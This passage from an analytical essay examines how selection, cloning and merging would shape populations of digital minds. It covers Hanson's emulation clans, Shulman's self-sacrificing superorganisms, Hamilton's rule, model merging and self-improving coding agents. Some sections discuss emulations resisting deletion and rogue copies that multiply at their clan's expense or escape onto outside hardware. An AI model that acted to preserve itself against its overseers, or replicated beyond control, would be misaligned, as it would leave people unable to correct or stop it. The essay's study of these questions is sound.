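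Averaging also removes only the luck that differs from copy to copy. If the owner gives 30 identical copies the same questions under the same conditions, all 30 may well give the same answers, and the last 29 sets add nothing. If one lineage happens to have practised on the test questions, all its copies benefit equally. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* raises a related problem: experiments in a world of clones would be very cheap, but the findings might not hold for anyone outside the clone studied. An employer who has tuned a work schedule on 10,000 copies of one mind can't be sure that it suits another mind, which is a reason to keep hiring copies of the first.

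More accurate testing also makes a population converge faster. Suppose two lineages remain, with 500 members each, and one is better by 0.15 units. If an owner tests every mind once, with as much luck in each score as before, and keeps the 100 highest scorers, about 57 will come from the better lineage and 43 from the worse one, which survives because of luck in the individual scores. At that rate, the better lineage needs about 17 rounds to reach 99% of the population. But the members of each lineage are copies, so the owner could compare the two lineages' average scores instead. This would identify the better lineage about 99 times in 100, and the owner could then fill every place from it in a single round.

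### Why Hanson expects a thousand clans

Hanson predicted on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. In his book, the figure is about a thousand. He said that ten billion humans might be available for scanning, but that only the few best would be in demand because they could be copied as many times as needed. Today the second-best surgeon has plenty of patients because the best one has only so many hours in a day, a limit that copying would remove.

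Low wages would also favor copying the best performers. Hanson thinks that once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs, and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft for the paperback edition, he estimates from the spread of current wages that the best human at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person. So even if copies of the best worker earned four times their hardware costs, copies of a median worker, paid at the same rate for their output, would earn slightly less than they cost to run.

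Hanson's other argument is based on the sizes of groups. Large groups are rarer than small ones, but how much rarer depends on the kind of group. Historically, doubling the size of a family cut the number of families at least that large to about a quarter, which statisticians call a tail power of two. For modern cities, nations and firms, doubling the size only halves the number, which is a tail power of one. Large groups can be even more dominant within a single industry. Hanson cites figures for 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods, where most product categories had a tail power below one and a few brands held most of the sales.

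He puts the difference down to how far a group's members succeed or fail together. People who share a surname mostly do so separately, while the branches of a firm share managers and a reputation. A clan's members would share their abilities and could share a reputation too, so he expects clans to vary in size as firms do, with a few dominating each occupation. Applying each tail power to 1,000 clans, and counting each clan as a lineage, gives very different populations:

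| Tail power | Groups with roughly this pattern | Share of the largest clan | Effective number of lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Families in the past | 1.6% | 510 |
| 1 | Cities, nations and firms today | 13% | 34 |
| 0.5 | Brands in a concentrated product category | 61% | 2.5 |

A forecast of 1,000 clans is therefore compatible with an effective number of 34, or with far fewer in any one occupation. The comparison with firms might even understate the concentration, because the difficulty of managing many kinds of business at once limits how much firms grow. A clan whose members work for thousands of unrelated employers does not have to manage those employers' businesses.

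### Why not just one clan?

A few hundred clans could survive even if employers want only the best, partly because the best lawyer is rarely also the best engineer. A hundred occupations with three leading clans each would support 300 clans if no clan led in more than one. Hanson expects that even the largest clan would probably make up no more than a third of the population.

Employers might also copy whole teams. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan agrees with Hanson that copying productive teams would let better firms rapidly displace worse ones. A firm that copies a successful team of six people from six clans preserves all six clans, including any that wouldn't have come first in a contest between individuals.

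The leads at the very top are also small. *Boost For Being Best* considers ten billion people whose abilities follow a bell curve. The best of them is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, but only about 0.15 above the second best. This makes the best person a little over 3% more productive than the second and 5% more productive than the third. If a 3% lead in productivity became a 3% lead in growth, a best clan that started equal in number to its closest rival would need about 155 rounds to make up 99% of the two clans' combined population.

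The best clan could also use its lead for something other than growth. Hanson argues that even under the harshest competition, it could earn a premium equal to its productivity advantage over the second-best clan. He calculates that this would pay for about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. At that wage, an employer gains nothing by choosing the best clan over the second best, so the second can stay in business. He considers 20 minutes an underestimate, partly because most abilities have more extreme values than a bell curve allows. That would also mean larger gaps between the top clans. If wages were equal, an employer who could measure even a 3% gap exactly would still hire only the best clan.

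Familiarity is part of what keeps the number of leading clans in the hundreds instead of many thousands. Hanson thinks that people might prefer to deal with a few hundred types they know well, and he expects the leading clans to discriminate against less common ones. Employers have another reason to favor established clans, because a newcomer's high score on a single test may be partly luck. Suppose a newcomer scores 2 units above average on one test with a reliability of 0.5. Its expected true lead is 1 unit. An established clan that averages only 1.5 units above average over 30 such tests has an expected true lead of about 1.45 units, so a sensible employer picks the established clan. The newcomer can overcome this if someone will pay to test more copies of it, which should be cheap for short tasks and expensive for jobs where quality takes years to show.

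### Which humans would owners copy?

Caplan agrees with Hanson that owners would copy very few humans but disagrees about which ones. In his first critique, for Econlib (2016), he notes that Hanson predicts emulations' behavior from how humans usually behave, while saying that only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans would be copied. Caplan asks why owners wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, he says, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of what would happen.

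Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that working habits have already varied a great deal. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, which suggests that long hours don't require an unusual sort of human. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he says the best evidence should come from the most productive people known today, and the ones he knows are not remotely robot-like. Caplan answers, in a reply Hanson reprints in *My Questions For Bryan*, that the whole analysis depends on who gets emulated, which no simple standard academic theory predicts.

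Neither Hanson nor Caplan has very direct evidence. Hanson's examples are productive people who can resign if they dislike their treatment, so they are weaker evidence about workers whose owners can delete them. Caplan's best example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked well under fear of execution. But in *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that Caplan also says Soviet and Nazi slaves normally had low productivity.

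Their disagreement is about what the owners' test would measure. When cloning is this fast, the first test in wide use could determine which kinds of minds survive. If early owners rank minds by obedience, the population may converge prematurely on a docile clan, losing within a few rounds more independent minds that would have done better work in the long run.

Hanson allows for a limited set of tweaks, which worries Alexander because he thinks they would be enough to remove most of what is human about emulations. Employers could give every worker the equivalent of a powerful stimulant without its side effects, or take control of the part of the brain that produces reward. If every clan received the same treatment, a clan that had succeeded because of its natural ability to concentrate would lose its lead. The number of lineages might not fall, but the minds in them would become more alike,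 so the effective number of lineages would overstate the remaining variety.

Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, another review of the book, disputes Hanson's expectation that copies won't resist being ended. The reviewer suspects that many would, since each emulates a complete human brain and has its own identity. Truncation selection with a fixed number of places requires most minds to give up theirs every round, so resistance would slow it down. The reviewer concedes that copies with only enough energy and computing time for their assigned tasks would have little chance to rebel. Alexander's account of the book suggests another answer, that the people who volunteered for copying would be those who saw the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting an afternoon. Owners would then be selecting for a relaxed attitude to deletion as well as for skill, which would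 further shrink the pool of suitable humans.

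## Clans of copies as units of selection

A copy has more reason to accept deletion if it cares about its replacement. A worker replaced by another copy of the same mind, rather than by a stranger, leaves behind someone with the same memories and plans. If most members of a clan accepted deletion for this reason, the clan could delete and replace them to suit the work, and competition for places would be mainly between clans.

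### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. A gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

In Hamilton's rule, rb > c, c is the reproduction the helper gives up, b is the reproduction the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient has the same gene through common descent. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so selection favors helping a sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so the rule becomes b > c. Selection then favors a sacrifice whenever it increases the clan's total reproduction, even if the copy that makes it leaves no descendants. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains the sterility of most body cells this way. A skin cell shares its genes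 with the egg or sperm cells, which can pass those genes to the next generation.

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots that foraged in groups of eight. A robot that pushed a food item to the right wall could keep the reward or share it among the other seven. The researchers set relatedness (r) by cloning some or all of a group's members, and varied the cost (c) and benefit (b) of sharing separately. Over 500 generations, sharing became common in every treatment where r was greater than c/b, and rare where r was smaller.

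The first generation of robots is just as relevant to digital minds, because its clones had no special tendency to help each other. Their genes were random, so the robots shared about half the time. The tendency to help clones evolved because robots in sharing groups left more descendants. Hamilton's rule predicts which traits will spread. *The inclusive fitness controversy* states it as a condition on three population statistics, none of which measures what an individual wants. An emulation of someone who fears death would probably fear deletion too, however many copies of it were running. Human evolution had little chance to produce a special concern for exact copies, since the closest thing to a copy that anyone met was an identical twin.

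How much AI systems help each other depends largely on how developers train them. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes being the same model from sharing a reward. Developers could reward two copies of one model for their joint work on a maths problem, or reward each copy only for its own part. They could also reward two different models jointly. Two unrelated models trained on a shared reward might therefore help each other more than two copies trained on separate rewards.

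Hamilton's rule also needs adjusting when places are scarce, because one mind's gain is then another's loss. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, measure relatedness against the competition:

R = (Q − K)/(1 − K)

Q is the chance that the recipient has the helper's gene, and K is the chance that a competing neighbour has it. If the helper knows that the recipient is a clan member, Q and the relatedness R are both 1, even if half the neighbours belong to the clan. But if the helper can't tell who will benefit, Q equals K and R is zero. A clan therefore gains by sacrifice only if its members can recognise each other, which should be easy for software. Once a clan has filled every place, there are no outsiders to displace, and selection no longer favours sacrifice.

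### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour emulations willing to die for their clan. He uses "superorganism", biologists' word for a colony of ants or bees, to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Shulman starts with the productivity of workers who don't mind being deleted. People work better at some moments than others, so an owner could save an emulation's state regularly and find the one in which it worked best. For each short job, the owner would start a copy from that state and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, the owner could save a new state once the emulation had learned the background, then run copies of that state on the separate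 parts.

Easy deletion would also allow experiments. A clan could teach a million copies by different methods, or alter their software to imitate drugs or surgery, then use the best result as the next template and delete the rest. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Some successful methods would work only on the mind they were tested on, so rivals couldn't use them and the clan's lead would grow.

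A superorganism could also trust its members, because copies made from a well-tested state would start with known loyalties and the clan could delete them before experience changed their values. If an improved emulation copied itself as fast as it could, its copies would drive wages down to the cost of hardware and earn little from the improvement. A clan with shared aims could agree to limit its numbers without relying on copyright law, and spend the profits on more experiments.

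Shulman points out that some people already have the views such willing minds would need. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another. If it is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, it will usually get more of what it wants if each cares about the other.

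The last step is selection. Once copying has pushed wages down towards the cost of hardware, a lineage with even a modest advantage can outbid the others, and self-concerned emulations can no longer afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to dominate an unregulated market. A country that banned them might fall behind one that didn't, and superorganisms might also be readier for war, since they could replace lost members. He made this argument about intelligent programs in general in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

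Superorganisms wouldn't necessarily be reduced to a single clan. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side and regularly reset to saved states. Enough of these treaties could amount to a world government that still contained several lineages.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson distinguishes two arguments, a general one that evolution leads to ever larger groups with shared values and a narrower one about emulations.

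Hanson thinks the general argument underestimates how hard it is to keep values the same. Teams share values more closely than nations do, and the parts of one brain more closely than the members of a species, which suggests that agreement gets harder as groups grow. Shulman seems to assume that a mind's values could fit in a small file that stays fixed while everything else adapts. If values are bound up with the rest of the mind, copies that adapt to different conditions will also come to have different values, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. And if sharing values more closely were worthwhile, Hanson says, it would justify groups somewhat larger than today's, but not one that spans the world.

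On emulations, his main objection is that a clan made of brief copies of one central mind would innovate less. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge, and the mind that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the mind best suited to it. Suppose copies that always restart at their peak do 1.5 times the work of copies left running, but learning on the job raises output by 1% a day. The copies left running catch up after about 41 days. Shulman's clan could save new states as it learned, but it would then have separate templates for separate trades and would have to keep their values consistent.

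Hanson also thinks screening for even more loyalty would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted humans to work in loyal teams.

He thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. Before copying, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. Farmers long faced similar terms when they couldn't get enough food from their land. Such deals would select for minds that accept them peacefully, but this selection would be much weaker than the selection needed to produce devotion to a superorganism. Clans would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from each other, so applying the same rights within a clan should cost little extra.

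In an addendum, Hanson concedes that training has an efficient scale, so all the workers in some range of tasks would be copies of one intensively trained emulation and would coordinate a bit better. He and Shulman therefore both expect large-scale copying and some selection for accepting deletion. They disagree about the cost of shared values and about how much of the gain depends on them. Hanson's contracts need someone to enforce them against a copy that changes its mind, while Shulman's superorganism can function without a court. Where courts work well, Hanson's clans could have most of the extra productivity even if their members were not devoted to shared values.

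Hanson is also more convincing on clan size, because most of the gains Shulman lists don't require an enormous clan. Research into the clan's own mind is an exception, since its cost per copy halves whenever the clan doubles.

### A world of clones

*What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of unfinished notes by the essayist Gwern, imagines where such research might lead in a world where humans reproduce mainly by cloning, so clan members share genes but not memories. A clan prone to coeliac disease would cook without gluten by default, and a member who left might not know that the family cooking had been preventing an illness. The clan's teachers would have taught thousands of nearly identical pupils. A clan might run 10 to 100 times as many experiments of the same quality as an organisation that tested the same number of unrelated people. Rivals would gain little by stealing the findings,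 since they might not hold for outsiders.

These clan secrets would make differences between clans larger and more heritable, which strengthens selection between clans. The Price equation can separate this from selection within clans by splitting the covariance into a part between clans and an average part within them. Exact copies have the same traits, so the part within clans is zero at the moment of copying. Learning can make it nonzero again, but only for skills that people go on to copy. Most of selection's effect would then come from some clans growing and others shrinking.

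Gwern also simulates a million people with 100 clones each, for a trait that is half heritable. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.77, or to 0.88 if people close to the average leave no clones. The fall depends on his doubtful assumption that the standard deviation within each clan is 0.29. The usual formula for a half-heritable trait gives 0.71, which would leave the total at 1. Either way, cloning a million different people preserves most of the original spread.

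Cloning might make some rare types, such as leaders and geniuses, more common. Gwern suggests that leadership or genius could require many traits at once, so that losing any one of them destroys the effect. Sexual reproduction breaks up such combinations, while cloning can repeat them thousands of times. He also expects clans to settle over many lifetimes into the occupations that suit them.

### How cells became organisms

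In what biologists call a "transition in individuality", things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new whole, as cells did when they formed the first animals. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), groups become units of selection when they vary and leave offspring groups that resemble them. Beehives meet these conditions, but human societies don't, because one society can expand and replace another without leaving offspring societies, much as grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of Britain.

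By this standard, a clan that only gets bigger isn't yet a full unit of selection. It would come closer if it founded daughter clans, each grown from one saved mind, as most animals grow from one cell. Howe and colleagues explain that when offspring grow from a single cell, one that inherits a selfish mutation consists entirely of selfish cells and does badly against offspring with none. Even high relatedness hasn't been enough in *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould whose separate cells gather into a group. Relatedness within its groups averages 0.98, yet some cells still avoid joining the sterile stalk, and the species has never become permanently multicellular.

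*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of forming a group, using a yeast strain whose daughter cells stayed attached, making each cluster a clone, and another whose free cells stuck together. For 24 weeks the researchers let 20 populations of each strain grow for a day at a time, then kept the yeast that sank fastest, which favours large groups. The clonal yeast gained a 28% advantage over its ancestor in the sinking stage and about 6% in growth. The sticky yeast improved mainly in growth. It sank 12 times as fast as its ancestor when tested alone, but had no clear advantage at sinking when the two competed, probably because its clumps also picked up ancestral cells.

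The clonal yeast also lost more variants by chance, because a useful mutation stayed in a few clusters instead of spreading through many. Clans could have the same problem. Suppose there are 1,000 equally fit clans of a million copies each. If each clan survives or disappears as a whole, chance alone would leave one line of descent after about 2,000 rounds, compared with about two billion if copies survived or disappeared individually. However, a round in which whole clans replace each other might take much longer.

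*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compares many organisms and finds that those that always start from one cell have no more cells or cell types than those that can reproduce by splitting. Organisms that set aside their reproductive cells early do have more cell types. A clan could do something similar by keeping a master copy that does no work and that no worker can alter. This would protect the clan's values, but the master wouldn't gain anything the workers learned.

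The competing unit may also be a team from several lineages. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, notes that a "single" AI agent today is often a group of instances based on more than one model. Copying a whole team preserves every clan in it. Rainey describes a similar effect in red and green bacteria. The green strain grew faster, and it took over when the researchers chose communities at random. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix, both strains survived all 35 rounds.

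### One clan, a thousand trades

Suppose a clan has a billion copies and has trained a million of them for each of 1,000 trades. The clan is a clonal monoculture by descent, so its effective number of lineages is 1. Applying the same formula to trades gives an effective number of 1,000 trades.

The clan would have some advantages over 1,000 separate lineages. A teaching method that worked for its plumbers would probably work for its accountants, and the clan could predict fairly well how long it would take to retrain workers from a dying trade. Members in different trades would also understand each other unusually well.

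The clan would do worse in trades that need unusual natural talent. Suppose half the variation in aptitude for each trade comes from general ability and half is specific to that trade. Among 1,000 lineages, the best at a given trade is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, while the lineage with the most general ability averages about 2.3 across trades. Under these assumptions, Hanson's objection to a single central mind implies that the clan would be nearly one standard deviation less apt than the best lineage in a typical trade. Training might make up for much of this gap, but rival lineages could train too.

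Shared weaknesses are a more serious problem. Suppose each lineage has an independent 1% chance of falling for a new kind of fraud. Among 1,000 lineages, about ten would fall for it, and the others could warn them. With only one lineage, there is a 99% chance that nobody falls for it and a 1% chance that everyone does, unless training in some trade removes the weakness. The expected number of victims is the same, but in a single clan, if anyone falls for the fraud, there is probably no one left to notice the mistake. A second copy can catch a slip that the first made because it was tired, but it may well agree with an error of judgement that comes from the mind they share.

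Insect colonies suggest that a clan might eventually take in other types. Howe and colleagues report that the earliest colonies with sterile workers descended from queens that mated with only one male. In many species, queens later began to mate with several males. By then the workers could no longer leave to found their own colonies, so they had less to gain from conflict. These more varied colonies can divide labour more efficiently or resist parasites better.

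### Conflict inside a clan

Experience could divide a clan even if every copy were exact. Gwern expects his clans to disagree about politics and religion, because those views depend less on genes than many traits do. Digital copies would start with the same politics, but a copy that managed the clan's money for ten years might see its interests differently from one that faced deletion every evening. Frequent resets would prevent this. Two copies could also come into conflict without changing if each cared mainly about itself and only one place was available.

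A variant that copies itself at the clan's expense would be more dangerous. Relatedness applies to the trait in question, so a new mutation has zero relatedness to the rest of the group even if everything else is identical. A copy that acquired an urge to multiply would share the clan's memories, but the others would not share the urge, and selection inside the clan would favour it. If the variant doubled every round, it would have about a billion descendants after 30 rounds. But if the clan deleted every worker and restarted from the master copy every ten rounds, the variant could never have more than about 1,000 descendants.

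Rogue copies can be compared to cancers. Howe and colleagues point out that a cancer's evolution usually ends when its host dies, before complex adaptations can evolve. A few cancers, found in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, have escaped this limit by spreading between animals. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, treats them as separate evolving populations that arose inside other organisms. A rogue copy that could pay for hardware elsewhere would be in a similar position, because it would survive the death of its clan.

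Policing can hold a group together even when relatedness is low. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so many of her workers are only half-sisters, and workers remove the eggs that other workers lay. Clan members could police each other too, but an argument or a bribe that turned one copy against the clan might also work on the copies sent to stop it.

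## Merging minds and sharing modules

The members of a clan remain separate minds even when they cooperate closely. People could also mix the contents of unrelated digital minds, either by merging whole minds into one or by sharing individual modules, with the rest of the receiving mind left unchanged.

Unlike sexual reproduction, merging minds and sharing modules pass on what minds have learned. A merged mind would start with what both of its parents knew, and a mind could take in a new module at any time. Merging need not end the parents' separate existence, because an owner could merge copies and keep the originals running.

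### Blending and particulate inheritance

In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a serious objection to Darwin's theory. Naturalists at the time generally assumed that offspring blended their parents' traits. An animal with a rare advantage would almost certainly mate with an ordinary one, so its offspring would have half the advantage and its grandchildren a quarter. Within a few generations selection would have almost nothing to act on.

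The same arithmetic applies to minds that merge by averaging. If minds pair up at random, and two minds with traits x and y merge into one with the trait (x + y)/2, the variance among the merged minds is (σ² + σ²)/4, half the original variance σ². After ten rounds, only about a thousandth of the original variance remains. In the standard case of 1,000 lineages, the standard deviation of growth rates would fall from one percentage point to about 0.03, and the average would not change.

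Fisher answered Jenkin's objection in 1930. Inheritance is particulate, meaning that genes pass whole from parent to child, so a gene with no visible effect in one generation can show its full effect in the next. He pointed out that if traits blended, new mutations would have to replace half the variance in every generation to keep it steady.

Modules that minds swap intact behave like genes. Suppose every mind has ten modules, and each module comes in an ordinary version and a better version that adds one task an hour. For each module, half the minds have the better version, independently of their other modules, so the average mind completes five extra tasks an hour. If random pairs swap modules, the number of minds with each version doesn't change, and the variance stays at about 2.5 however long the swapping continues. About one mind in 1,024 has all ten better versions, and an owner who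 finds it can clone it. If random pairs merge by averaging instead, then after ten rounds about 95% of minds complete between 4.9 and 5.1 extra tasks an hour, and none comes close to ten.

Copying a module, unlike swapping, can change how common each version is, because the copy may replace the recipient's own version. If every mind copies the better version, they soon all have the same one.

Blending also makes the effective number of lineages a misleading measure of diversity. Suppose each mind in the standard case contributes to two mergers a round, which keeps the population at 1,000. If a merged mind counts half towards each parent, every original lineage keeps its old share. The effective number therefore stays at 1,000 while the minds become nearly identical. Assessing the diversity of merged minds requires measuring how much they differ as well as tracing where they came from.

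Variance falls more slowly if minds mostly merge with others like themselves. If merging partners' traits have correlation r, each round of merging leaves (1 + r)/2 of the variance. If r stays at 0.8, about 35% of the variance remains after ten rounds.

### Coalescing minds

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe minds that merge by forming connections with each other, without averaging anything. They use the split brain as their model. Some 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and cutting them produces two minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Connecting two brains with millions of artificial fibres should produce one mind that can draw on both sets of memories.

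Sotala and Valpola prefer joining minds through an exocortex, a prosthesis that would extend the brain's outer layer. Integrating it with its owner's brain would take at least days, and more likely months or years, because each region has to learn what the other's signals mean. Two people could then link their exocortices, and several streams of thought might share one store of memories. Joining emulations would be a software problem, since a connection between neurons in two emulated brains might not differ essentially from a connection within one. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they leave out many details. They argue that coalescence is possible but don't offer a design for it.

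A coalesced mind would keep all of its parents' knowledge. If a physicist and an economist coalesced, the new mind could notice links between the two fields that neither parent would have known to look for. But repeated coalescence would quickly reduce the number of separate minds. If 1,000 minds coalesced in pairs, round after round, only one would be left after ten rounds. If the population were then made up entirely of copies of that mind, it would be a clonal monoculture, even though it descended from all 1,000 original minds.

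Many minds might refuse to join. Some would want to keep their identities or their secrets. Others would fear sabotage, since an enemy could build a flawed mind and send it to join a rival coalescence. Even willing partners might discover disagreements after coalescing. For example, two communists could find that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

Sotala and Valpola nevertheless expect selection to weaken this reluctance. If coalescing makes minds more productive, "coalescence-ready" minds that don't care about preserving their identities could come to dominate. They compare such minds to bacteria, which accept useful genes from their neighbours and gain nothing by protecting a genetic identity.

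In the most extreme case they consider, coalesced minds share almost all their memories and differ only in their ultimate goals. That would require transferring knowledge without the preferences that go with it, which they list among the open questions. If knowledge and preferences can't be separated, minds that share memories widely will also come to want similar things.

### Merging neural networks

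Developers already merge artificial neural networks, by cruder means. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. The simplest way to merge two networks is to average their corresponding weights.

Another method takes advantage of how developers make specialists, which is often to give copies of one general network, the base model, extra training for different jobs. Subtracting the base model's weights from a specialist's leaves a list of changes called a task vector. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, write the merger of specialists A and B as

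merged weights = base weights + λ × (changes in A + changes in B)

where λ is an adjustable factor. If some weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in A and 0.40 in B, the changes are 0.20 and −0.10. With λ = 1 the merged weight is 0.60. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.55, the same as the plain average.

Evolutionary merging searches for good mixtures by making many merged networks and keeping those that score best. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) used it to combine a language model trained for mathematics with one trained to carry out tasks such as shopping on a website. Their program keeps an archive of 15 models. At each step it picks two, cuts their lists of weights at a random point, and mixes the weights before the cut in one ratio and those after it in the reverse ratio. The new model enters the archive if it scores higher than the worst one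 there.

Two further rules protect variety. All the models that can answer a given test question share a fixed reward for it, so a model earns more from questions that few others can answer. And the program tends to choose a second parent that does well where the first does badly. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three runs for the merged models:

| Model | Maths problems | Web shopping | Average |
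|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 74.2 | 0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merged, full method | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Merged, ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| Merged, one mixing ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

If abilities averaged the way weights do, an even merger would score about 40 in maths and 44 in shopping. The full method scored 40 in maths, but it kept nearly all of the shopping specialist's skill. So averaging weights doesn't necessarily average abilities, and Jenkin's arithmetic is only a rough guide to merging networks.

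Merging can also preserve an ability that nobody selected for. Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators and scored the results only on Japanese captions. The final model could still draw from English captions. When it was given the same caption in both languages, its two pictures had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the best of its parent models.

The ordinary genetic algorithm did nothing to protect variety, and its archive collapsed to almost a single solution. In an earlier experiment on recognising handwritten digits, the same kind of algorithm did better at first when it merged models than when it only mutated them. But with merging it got stuck sooner, at a worse solution, because each merger removed some of the differences that made merging useful.

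### The need for a common ancestor

Merging networks is only useful if they differ in what they can do, but their weights must be similar enough to combine. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a shared starting point perhaps the most critical condition. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their units in a different order, and averaging the tenth unit of one with the tenth unit of the other then combines unrelated values and gives a useless result. Specialists trained from one base model usually have weights in the same region of good solutions, so the weights between them tend to work too.

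*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) reports that the great majority of merging methods assume the models share starting weights and architecture. Even with common ancestry, merging doesn't always work. According to *Darwin Family* (2026), simple averaging and task vectors work well for parents with similar functions and training histories but often fail for dissimilar specialists.

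Researchers disagree about whether some networks are easier to merge than others. *Will it Merge?* (2026), which tested one type of small add-on to a base model, concludes that they are, and that ease of merging depends mainly on the network itself rather than its partners. Zhou and colleagues trained copies of one image model on 20 tasks, giving 190 possible pairs, and tried five merging methods. They found that success depended on the partner and the method. The most consistent sign of a good match was that further training would push both networks' weights in similar directions, but even a combination of 28 measurements predicted the results only moderately well, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.70.

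If *Will it Merge?* is right, selection could favour a general readiness to merge, much as Sotala and Valpola expect. If success depends on the pair, a population might instead split into groups whose members merge only with each other. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that such groups would amount to species. They also suspect, but haven't tested, that a model that drifted too far from the others would stop producing workable offspring, fall behind and die out. Either way, selection would tend to keep useful differences within a family of networks and discard families too unusual to merge with it.

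Some developers are trying to make merging more particulate, so that the merged network receives each parent's skills as separate units. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) favors networks with many weights set to zero, so that one parent's active weights can go where the other's are zero. To the extent that this works, merging becomes more like sharing modules.

### Combining improvements

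Fisher and the geneticist Hermann Muller argued in the early 1930s that mixing genes speeds up adaptation. When two useful mutations appear in different lineages of a clonal population, only one lineage can take over, and the other mutation is lost when its lineage dies out. Biologists now call this clonal interference. With recombination, one descendant can inherit both mutations.

Suppose ten lineages have each found a different improvement worth 1% in growth. Without exchange, the winner has to rediscover the other nine. Even if it found each one as soon as the last had spread, ten sweeps through 1,000 places would take about 11,500 rounds, at about 1,150 rounds each. With free exchange, all ten improvements could spread at once, in roughly the time one takes.

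Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, compared a population of AI agents whose lineages were isolated with one whose lineages shared what they learned. The agents used existing language models to write software, and they could rewrite their own tools and working methods but not the models' weights. In the isolated population, which followed an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent came from one parent and learned only from that parent's records. In the other population, two parents at a time pooled their records, including the changes each had made to its own code and an attempt at a task it had failed. Each parent then used the whole pool to produce a revised version of itself. Both populations produced about 60 agents for the main test, in which agents try to fix problems in real software.

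| | Isolated lineages | Sharing lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, software repair | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Fifth-best agent, software repair | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Best agent, programming in several languages | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Ancestors that contributed to the best repair agent | 9 | 17 |
| Important tools in the best repair agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |

The last row looks very much like clonal interference. Other branches of the isolated population had discovered the four tools that its best agent lacked but had no way to pass them on. Sharing also helped agents recover from damage. When Weng and colleagues put a bug into an agent's code, the agent fixed it in 1.4 rounds on average if it had a healthy partner, but needed five if it was isolated.

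The size of the advantage is uncertain because the main results are single figures without a range. Parent selection in the sharing population also rewarded novelty, which may account for some of the gain. The gap between the best and fifth-best agents was about 13 points with sharing and 12 without, so sharing didn't bring the top agents' scores closer together, though their designs could still have become more alike.

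Recombination can do harm when traits work only in combination. If genius requires many traits at once, as Gwern suggests it may, replacing one of them can ruin the rest. Digital minds could avoid most of this loss, because an owner can try a new module in a copy, keep the original, and delete the copy if it does worse.

### Sweeps of whole minds and sweeps of modules

Copying whole minds for their speed also spreads incidental traits, such as a fondness for Bach. If the speed comes from a separable module, other minds can copy the module and keep their own tastes.

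Which of these happens depends on how fast the module moves compared with how fast the lineage grows. Suppose one of N equal lineages gets a module that raises its growth by s. In each round every mind meets one other at random, and a mind without the module copies it with probability m if the other has it. Growth and copying both spread the module, but only growth enlarges the original lineage, which gets a fraction s/(s + m) of the module's spread on a logarithmic scale. By the time every mind has the module, the original lineage's share of the population is

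N^(−m/(s + m))

With 1,000 lineages that are otherwise equal, and enough minds in each for chance not to matter, the results are:

| Copying probability, m | Final share of the original lineage | Effective number of lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 1 |
| One tenth of s | 53% | 3.5 |
| Equal to s | 3.2% | about 520 |
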